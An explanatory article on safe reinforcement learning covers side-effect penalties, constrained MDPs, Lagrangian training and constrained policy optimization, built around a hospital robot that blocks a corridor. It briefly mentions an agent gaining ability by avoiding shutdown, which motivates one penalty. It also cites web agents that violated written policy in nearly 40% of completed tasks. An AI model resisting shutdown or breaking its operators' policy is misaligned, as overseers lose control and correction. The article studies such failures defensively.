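# Cumulative-cost constraints and runtime shields as controls on side effects during a plan

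## What harm can a plan do that its final state does not show?

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that is not part of its task. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a delivery robot or a program that tidies a disk. People who give an agent a goal mostly describe what they want done and leave out nearly everything they want left alone, because the full list would be too long to write. In the standard example, a robot breaks a vase that stands on its shortest path because its instructions did not mention the vase.

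Researchers have responded with general penalties for changing the world. Most of these penalties are based on comparing the world as the agent left it with the world as it was before, or as it would have been without the agent. Such a comparison would reveal a broken vase, but not a door that stood open for an hour and is now locked again. Safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety requirements, has three tools that apply to the whole course of events: budgets on accumulated cost, logical rules about what must never happen, and shields that block unsafe actions. How much these tools can add depends on how much harm the state comparisons miss.

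### Trajectories, baselines and a blocked corridor

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In classical planning, an older and simpler setting, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, and the agent computes a plan, a fixed sequence of actions from the initial state to a goal state.

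Executing a policy or a plan produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) writes it as

$$\tau = \langle s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, a_T, s_T \rangle,$$

and lets the severity of a side effect depend on all of $\tau$. The final state $s_T$ is just the last entry, so any function of $s_T$ alone gives the same value to two trajectories that end in the same place.

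An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world, without needing a list of forbidden changes. It measures change against a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual baseline as a scenario in which the agent does nothing. The other common baseline is the starting state.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a part. The short route earns a reward of 10, but the robot blocks an emergency corridor for 4 minutes on the way. The long route blocks nothing but earns 6, because the part arrives later. Both routes end in the same state, with the part delivered and the corridor clear. The harm of the short route is that nobody could have got a stretcher through the corridor during those 4 minutes. A robot that only maximises reward takes the short route, so an impact measure helps here only if it makes the robot take the long one.

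### Never disturb, or put back afterwards

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) drew the distinction needed in the corridor case. They asked how a planning program could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, and proposed two kinds of constraint, called dont-disturb and restore.

Let $w_0$ describe the world at the start, $w_j$ the world after the $j$-th action and $w_n$ the world after the last one. Let $C$ be a condition with a blank in it, such as "file $f$ is compressed", and let $\theta$ fill the blank with a particular object. The notation $w \models C\theta$ says that the condition holds of that object in $w$. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

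$$\text{if } w_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } w_j \models C\theta.$$

It satisfies restore($C$) with respect to a goal $G$ if, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } w_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (w_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta).$$

Dont-disturb must hold after every action, while restore must hold only after the last one. The extra clause in restore exempts the agent when the goal requires the condition to be false. This gives a strict order of priority: dont-disturb, then the user's goal, then restore. The agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by violating dont-disturb, but if obeying a command means leaving a file uncompressed, the file stays uncompressed.

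Both definitions use the starting state as their reference point, so the agent is responsible only for violations it adds. If a rule says that all of a user's files must be unreadable to others, and one is already readable when the agent starts, the agent need not fix it. This also makes any set of dont-disturb constraints consistent, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to be true over some interval, consistency is undecidable.

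Weld and Etzioni's main example is a software agent with orders to bring disk use below 90%. It could comply by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, the user adds the constraint

$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file})),$$

meaning that every file must either have a tape backup or still exist. The planner considers deleting *paper.tex*. Before adding the action to the plan, it checks each effect of the action against each constraint and works out when the two would conflict. Here the conflict arises if *paper.tex* is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

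- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, there is nothing to protect. This fails, because *paper.tex* exists.
- **Confront:** if the action has the effect only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false first. This fails too, because deletion is unconditional.
- **Evade:** the planner can arrange for the other half of the constraint to be true, which here means copying the file to tape before deleting it.
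- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space.

So the agent archives the file or leaves it alone. The check takes little compute, and its time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint.

The planner treats restore constraints more loosely. It first finds a plan for the goal, ignoring clean-up, then adds clean-up goals, such as recompressing the files it had to uncompress. If it finds no way to achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next, which is more lenient than the formula. The procedure can also miss a tidy plan that exists. If two actions would serve the goal equally well and the planner picks the one whose mess can't be cleaned up, the second phase fails, even though the other action would have left no mess.

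A variation on the deletion example shows the difference between the two constraints more clearly. Suppose the agent holds *paper.tex* in memory, deletes it from the disk, does its work, and writes the file back. The final state is identical to the first, so the plan satisfies a restore constraint on the file's existence. But it violates dont-disturb, because for a while the file was neither on disk nor on tape, and an interruption during that time would have lost it.

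The corridor example has the same structure. Under restore(corridor clear), both routes are allowed, and the robot takes the short one, worth 10. Under dont-disturb(corridor clear), the short route would violate the constraint as soon as the robot entered the corridor, so the robot takes the long route and gives up 4 units of reward. If there were no long route, it would have to refuse the delivery.

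To get this precision, Weld and Etzioni made the strong assumptions that their agent knows the initial state completely, that only the agent changes the world, and that its actions have certain outcomes. They also considered using general temporal logic to describe harm, but set it aside as computationally intractable. Someone still has to write down that files and corridors matter, a burden that impact measures are meant to remove.

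### Measures computed on the final state

The plainest impact measure asks for a plan that leaves the world as close as possible to how it was. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the definition for classical planning. Write $\delta(s_0,\pi)$ for the state in which plan $\pi$ ends, and let $d$ be a distance between states. The plan $\pi$ is change-minimising if no other plan $\pi'$ for the same goal has

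$$d(\delta(s_0,\pi'), s_0) < d(\delta(s_0,\pi), s_0).$$

A simple way to measure side effects is to compare the first and last states and count the facts that the plan changed but the goal did not mention. In one test problem, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil into every cell it touches. The oil stays where it spills, so this comparison detects it. An ordinary planner's solution left 17 such changes, and a planner that minimised them left 13. Minimising reduced the count from 5 to 1 in a floor-tiling problem but did not reduce it in one of the storage problems.

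The hospital robot's two routes end in the same state, so any distance function $d$ receives the same two arguments and returns the same number for both. The definition therefore counts both plans as change-minimising, and the choice between them depends on the reward.

A subtler idea is that side effects matter because somebody may want to do something else in the same environment later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this into an auxiliary reward, which the agent receives on top of the reward for its current task:

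$$\beta\, D(s_T)\,\big[F(1)\,V_1^*(s_T) + F(2)\,V_2^*(s_T) + \dots\big].$$

In this formula, $s_T$ is the state after $T$ steps, whether or not the task is finished. Each index $i$ stands for a possible future task of reaching some goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, which the paper sets equal for all states. $V_i^*(s_T)$ is the value of the best policy for task $i$ starting from $s_T$. It equals the expectation of $\gamma^{N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of steps to the goal, so it is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if the goal is out of reach. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of future tasks relative to the present one. $D(s_T)$ is 1 if the state is terminal and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

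Because of $D$, the reward also counts earlier steps, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ each has a hundredth of the weight of the last step. In the corridor example, both routes have the same terminal term. At earlier steps, the sum depends only on the robot's distance from each possible goal, and a robot in the corridor can still reach all of them. A second version of the reward compares the robot with a reference agent that does nothing, so that the robot has no reason to interfere with other agents for the sake of future tasks. When outcomes are certain, this version creates the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty.

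### Measures computed at every step

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty at every time step, so the agent receives $r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$, where $s'$ is the baseline. This looks like the right shape for catching harm along the way, and whether it does so depends on $d$. They first define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

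$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the formula reduces to the probability that the agent can get there at all. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

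Relative reachability uses an average so that the penalty grows with the number of states lost. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so it gave the same maximal penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend a stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Comparing the agent with one that had done nothing since the start can reward it for undoing its own good work, a problem called offsetting. Since some effects take time to appear, they also simulate the agent doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare what happens in each case.

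Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each function $R_i$, the number $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and acted perfectly for $R_i$ afterwards. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in these numbers:

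$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The agent divides this by $\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, to remove the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards, and then maximises

$$R - \lambda\cdot\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task reward $R$.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. One reason is that an agent gains ability by avoiding shutdown, and the designers want to penalise that.

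If the robot in the corridor can undo each of its moves with one further move, and can carry the part back if asked, every state is reachable from every other. With $\gamma_r = 1$, all the reachabilities then equal 1, so every difference in $d_{RR}$ is zero and the penalty is zero at each of the 4 minutes. The totals remain 10 and 6 for any value of $\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues report the same behaviour in one of their experiments, where an agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt. The undiscounted penalty is zero because the agent can put the vase back.

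Discounting changes the size of the penalties but does not change the conclusion. A move can put a state at most one step further away than standing still would have, so with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the penalty for a move is at most 0.01 before multiplying by $\beta$. This penalty applies to movement in general, so it also falls on the long route, which has more moves. Standing still incurs no penalty, because the action and the baseline are then the same. A robot that parks in the emergency corridor is therefore penalized for driving in but not for staying.

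AUP gives the same result. If the robot does nothing, $a$ equals $\varnothing$ and the penalty is zero. If it makes a move it can undo, each auxiliary value shifts by about one step's delay. With non-negative auxiliary rewards that depend only on the state, the scaled penalty cannot exceed $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At Turner and colleagues' default settings, $\gamma = 0.996$ and $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty lowers the reward for each move by less than 0.003, while the gap between the routes is 4. Lower values of $\gamma$ raise the penalty, but Turner and colleagues found that they make the agent reluctant to move at all, since the auxiliary values then depend on its immediate surroundings.

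Relative reachability and AUP are computed at every step but can still miss harm done along the way, because they measure what the agent could still do from its current state. A robot that blocks a corridor for 4 minutes takes options away from people who want to pass through it, but loses none of its own.

### Harm that leaves a trace

These measures do catch harm that lasts. Suppose the robot in the example breaks a fire door that nobody can repair as it squeezes through the corridor. Half of all states in the model have an intact door, and the robot can no longer reach any of them. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the relative reachability penalty is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}$, even though nobody had to mention fire doors when specifying it. Under the stepwise baseline this penalty applies once, so the short route is worth $10 - \beta/2$ and the robot prefers the long route when $\beta$ exceeds 8.

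Experiments in gridworlds, small artificial environments made of squares, support this. In one, an agent must push a box aside, and the quickest way jams the box permanently in a corner. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe shortcut and 1 is the best safe behaviour, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) found that an agent without a penalty scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1. The future-task reward reduced side effects per episode from 1 to 0 in a vase environment and from 2 to 0 in a puzzle with two boxes. When a neural network approximated the reward, the averages were higher, at 0.12 and 0.53. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to keep their agent from jamming a crate in a corner.

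Comparing the final state with a baseline detects lasting harm only under two conditions. First, the state description must include the damage. If the model cannot represent whether a vase is broken, no measure of distance between states will count the breakage. Second, the harm must be absent from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash at any moment. Spilling coffee on the seats leaves them no worse off than a crash would, so the penalty for it is zero.

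Delayed effects are even harder to handle. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens its front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with forward simulation, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so closing the door brings no benefit. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the do-nothing policy from the start of the task in their later method. The vase is intact in that comparison, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

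The crates, boxes and vases in these tests all stay damaged until the episode ends, so the results don't measure temporary harm. The larger benchmark introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) has a similar limit in its scoring. Its randomly generated levels are built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by fixed rules. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that AUP did well there with a single auxiliary reward, leaving alone green cells that an ordinary agent disturbed. But *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife computes its overall side-effect score after the episode ends, averaging the state over further steps so that the patterns can settle. An agent that destroyed a pattern and rebuilt it before the end would score as if it had done no damage. SafeLife also offers an optional per-step penalty for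 training.

Scoring agents by task success misses many policy violations in practice. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Levy and colleagues of web agents that managed code repositories and shop orders under a written policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. Some of these violations may well have been detectable from a closer look at the end state, so the figure shows only that task success is a poor proxy for compliance.

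Conversely, *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) argues that safety checks which read only the agent's trajectory miss harms that are visible in the resulting state of the computer. In that paper, "trajectory" means only the record of the agent's activity, and the resulting state is a separate source of evidence. A trajectory in the full sense contains every state including the last, so a rule over trajectories can cover both the harms that the final state shows and those it does not, provided that somebody observes the states.

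### Harm that is over before the plan is

Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, describe a plan for buying groceries: unlock the house, go to the store with the door open, come back, and lock up. The final state is fine, but the house was open to anyone for most of the trip. Unlike the door with the vase behind it, this one need not lead to any damage, so the objection is to the exposure itself.

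They define a within-plan version of change minimisation, which adds up the distance from the initial state over every state the plan $a_1,\dots,a_k$ passes through:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(\delta(s_0, a_1,\dots,a_i),\, s_0).$$

The best plan has the smallest sum. Klassen and McIlraith left computing it to future work, and the main text of the 2022 paper covers only side effects that hold once the plan is finished. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), suggests a related idea, a monitor that tracks which side effects have occurred or might occur during execution.

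The sum counts a blocked corridor, but it also counts every other change. Suppose the robot takes one action per minute. The short route takes 8 minutes and blocks the corridor for 4 of them, while the long route takes 13 minutes and never blocks it. If the distance counts both whether the robot is away from its dock and whether the corridor is blocked, the short route scores $8 + 4 = 12$ and the long route scores 13, so the robot takes the short route and blocks the corridor. If the distance counts only the corridor, the scores are 4 and 0, and the robot takes the long route. The sum favors the long route once someone has specified which change matters, but it is then no longer a general measure of change.

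The designer could instead keep a permanent record of the temporary harm by adding a marker to the state that switches on when the robot blocks the corridor and never switches off. Relative reachability would then treat the marker like the broken fire door, with the same penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The penalty would be no larger for 4 minutes than for one, unless the marker were a counter. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* advises against enlarging the state description in this way because it can introduce new risks and requires extensive data collection. A state that logged everything would also make every move irreversible, including harmless ones, and the penalty would again fall on movement in general. A useful marker has to be specific to the corridor, so the designer must again name the harm and decide how much each minute of it should count.

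## What does a budget on cumulative cost promise?

A designer who wants to keep the corridor clear can attach a cost to blocking it. A cost function assigns each state-action pair a non-negative number $c(s,a)$ for the harm it does. The agent adds up these numbers over the trajectory and keeps the total separate from the reward. If each minute of blocking has a cost of 1, the short route has a total cost of 4. Clearing the corridor afterwards doesn't lower that total, so it includes harm that leaves no trace in the final state.

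A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function and a budget $d$. The standard theory comes from Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $J_r$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. A problem can also have several cost functions, each with its own budget. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over everything that varies between runs: the starting state, chance events in the environment, and the agent's own random choices. The budget therefore limits an average, and a single run may exceed it.

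### One minute per delivery

Suppose the hospital allows an average of one minute of blocking per delivery, without discounting. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $4p$ and its expected reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$. The budget requires $4p \le 1$, so the best choice is $p = 1/4$, with an expected reward of 7. A robot that cannot randomise has to take the long route every time and gets 6. The randomising robot meets the budget by blocking the corridor for 4 minutes on a quarter of its deliveries, on average, and leaving it clear on the rest.

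Larger problems have the same structure, and a linear program solves them. The unknowns are the state-action frequencies $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $\mu(s')$ for the probability of starting in $s'$, the program is

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

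The second line requires that visits to $s'$ equal starts in $s'$ plus transitions into $s'$. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains how to get the policy from the solution by division, $\pi(a|s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. In states that the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action.

The program also shows where the randomness comes from. A linear program has a best solution at a corner of its feasible region. Without the budget, the corners correspond to deterministic policies, so an ordinary MDP never requires an agent to randomise. The budget cuts through the region and creates new corners between the old ones. In the corridor example, the region is a line segment from "always long" to "always short", and the budget cuts it a quarter of the way along.

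The agent needs little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, an agent with $K$ constraints never has to randomise in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted sums.

Banning randomness altogether can reduce the achievable reward by as much as the difference between the best and the worst policy, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The post also acknowledges that randomised decisions raise questions of accountability. For example, a hospital might struggle to defend a robot that decides at random whether to block an emergency corridor.

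An average over starting states can hide unevenly distributed harm. Suppose half of all deliveries start in a wing from which the robot never needs the corridor. The robot can then take the short route on half of the remaining deliveries and still average one minute, so people near the corridor face twice as much blocking as before. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, rules this out by requiring the budget to hold from every starting state.

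Discounting also weakens the budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per minute, a 4-minute blockage that begins 100 minutes into a shift counts as only 1.4 minutes. If that were the shift's only delivery, a budget of 1 would let the robot take the short route 69% of the time. Late harm counts for less than early harm, even though people in the corridor wait just as long.

### Why a fixed penalty does not do the same

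A simpler idea is to subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each minute of cost, so that the robot maximises $r - \lambda c$. The short route is then worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and the long route 6. If $\lambda < 1$, the robot always takes the short route and uses four times its budget. If $\lambda > 1$, it always takes the long route and earns 6. If $\lambda = 1$, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 6, so the robot has no reason to prefer the mixture with $p = 1/4$ to blocking the corridor every time.

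This happens because the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only an equal mix protects a player if the opponent adapts.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that monitors two regions from a base. From a region it can stay or return to the base, and from the base it must move to a region. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing its next move with a fair coin toss at every step.

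Now replace the requirements with a bonus for each step in a region, and let each step at the base earn 1:

- If the bonuses differ, the best policy spends no time, in the long run, in the region with the smaller bonus.
- If they are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the base at every second step. That leaves half its time for the two regions, so at least one of them gets less than a third.
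- If they are equal and above 1, the agent settles in one region for good.
- If both are exactly 1, all policies score the same.

No choice of bonuses makes the required behaviour the agent's unique best option.

A fixed penalty can work when the budget is zero. In the corridor example, any $\lambda$ above 1 keeps the robot out. But the designer has to know this threshold, which depends on the rewards. If the short route's reward rose to 20, the threshold would rise to 3.5, and a penalty of 2 would no longer keep the robot out. A budget in minutes would not need changing.

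Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how sensitive training can be to the size of a penalty. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but attached a cost to leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised reward and accumulated very large costs, while with a penalty of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

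### A multiplier that moves during training

The linear program requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. An agent controlled by a neural network usually has neither, so most researchers turn to the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Here the penalty $\lambda$ is a multiplier that the training program adjusts. The procedure is called primal-dual training, because it alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable):

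1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
3. Estimate the average cost $J_c$ of the new policy.
4. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and start again.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when it is under. In the corridor example, the right value of $\lambda$ is 1, because each extra minute of budget would raise the best expected reward by 1.

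Here is the loop for the corridor with $\eta = 0.1$, if the robot finds the best route for the current $\lambda$ in every round and takes the long route when the two tie:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Route | Minutes blocked | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | short | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | short | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | short | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | long | 0 | 1.1 |
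| 6 | 1.1 | long | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | long | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | short | 4 | 1.2 |

From round 5 on, the robot repeatedly takes the long route three times and then the short route once. The average over these rounds is exactly right, with one minute of blocking and a reward of 7, but no single policy is right. If training stops after round 8, the hospital gets a robot that blocks the corridor on every delivery. A smaller $\eta$ narrows the swings in $\lambda$, but the robot still switches between the two routes.

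A neural network changes more gradually than this robot, and its oscillation has a further cause. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update accumulates past errors in the multiplier, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it can be too high by the time the cost falls. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost climbs again.

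Better cost estimates would not remove the problem. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the multiplier that minimises it is either zero or as large as possible. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this penalty stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the budget, so the correction comes only after a violation.

Whether the policy converges can also depend on which of the two updates is faster. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions, much like the corridor. When the multiplier updates faster than the policy, the policy converges, though slowly. When the policy updates faster, it keeps switching between its extremes. According to the post, nearly all two-speed methods in the CMDP literature update the policy faster.

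Most convergence guarantees for primal-dual training therefore apply to a mixture of all the policies from the training loop. To deploy the mixture, an operator must store every policy and draw one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that a policy drawn this way may violate the constraints badly. In practice people deploy the last policy, to which the guarantee does not apply. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports oscillation around the solution in simple simulations, so the missing guarantee reflects a real failure to converge and not just weak proofs.

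Researchers have proposed several remedies. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier update, one that responds to the current error and one to its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances, and treats the earlier updates as special cases. Lu and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian for violations and prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring the final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the budget. Their general proof assumes a solver that can nearly optimise the policy in each round. They provide such a solver for small problems and for simple classes of policy.

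Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the oscillation. Their policy takes $\lambda$ as an extra input, and $\lambda$ keeps changing after deployment. They prove that the long-run average then meets the constraints with probability one. A hospital robot with such a policy would take the short route on about every fourth delivery.

### What the zero duality gap does and does not give

Primal-dual training would be pointless if adjusting $\lambda$ led to the wrong reward even in principle. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, ruled this out under certain conditions. For each $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It is never below the best reward achievable within the budget, so the lowest point of $D$ is the tightest upper bound of this kind. The duality gap is the distance between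 that bound and the truth. In the corridor example,

$$D(\lambda) = \max(10 - 3\lambda,\ 6 + \lambda),$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 7. This is the reward of the best randomised policy, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not randomise, its best reward would be 6 and the gap would be 1.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, a class of policies that includes every way of randomising, and Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly below the budget. The long route satisfies Slater's condition because it costs 0 and the budget is 1. The condition always fails when the budget is zero, because no policy can have a negative cost. The theorem therefore does not cover a total ban, although the linear program still closes the gap in small problems such as the corridor.

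For neural networks, the proof bounds the gap, and the bound shrinks as the network gets better at approximating arbitrary policies. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover the usual networks, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the gap is generally not zero when a fixed set of parameters describes the policy. The convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for every $\lambda$.

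Paternain and colleagues tested the theory in a gridworld with two bridges, one of them unsafe but on the shorter path. They required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the safe one. When they computed the best policy exactly for each $\lambda$, the gap effectively vanished. When they merged groups of squares so that the agent could not tell them apart, the gap grew, and with the coarsest merging the agent failed to learn the task.

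The 2019 paper concluded that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. The same four researchers qualified this in a 2021 paper on state augmentation, showing that such methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy, even when the duality gap is zero. The corridor example shows how both results can be true. The theorem guarantees that $\lambda = 1$ and a value of 7 are correct, but the two routes score equally at $\lambda = 1$, so knowing $\lambda$ is not enough to determine how often the robot should take each one.

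### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the budget, not just the policy at the end. Their method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), does not carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. At each update it solves a small constrained problem near the current policy $\pi_k$. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest estimated reward such that

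$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with what $\pi_k$ does on average. The expectation takes states from runs of the old policy and actions from the new one, so the left side of the first condition predicts the new policy's cost from data the agent already has. The second condition keeps the prediction reasonable by limiting the average Kullback-Leibler divergence $\bar{D}_{KL}$ between the two policies' action probabilities.

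Since the prediction can be wrong, the guarantee is approximate. If the agent solves the small problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. Even if $\epsilon_c$ were only 0.1, the bound would permit a cost of 140 above the budget. It is a worst-case figure and actual violations are usually far smaller, but it is too loose to certify a robot.

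The practical algorithm adds further approximations. It replaces the reward and cost with linear estimates computed from a sample of runs. If no nearby policy appears to meet the budget, it takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin on most tasks by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

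*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a weakness in the recovery step when the budget is zero. In its example, the only reward lies in a second state, where one action is safe and the other has a cost. A new agent sometimes picks the costly action there. The step that lowers cost fastest makes the agent less likely to enter the second state, so it never collects the full reward. The paper's method requires only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction at each update, so the agent can still learn the safe action in that state.

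### Violations during training

Costs incurred during training matter when an agent learns in the real world. If a robot blocks corridors while it is learning, meeting the limit later doesn't undo that. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with primal-dual training on tasks where simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. They used 5 random seeds for each point-shaped robot and 10 for each of the others. CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it on the simpler tasks. Primal-dual training usually met the limit in the end, but its costs went above or below the limit along the way.

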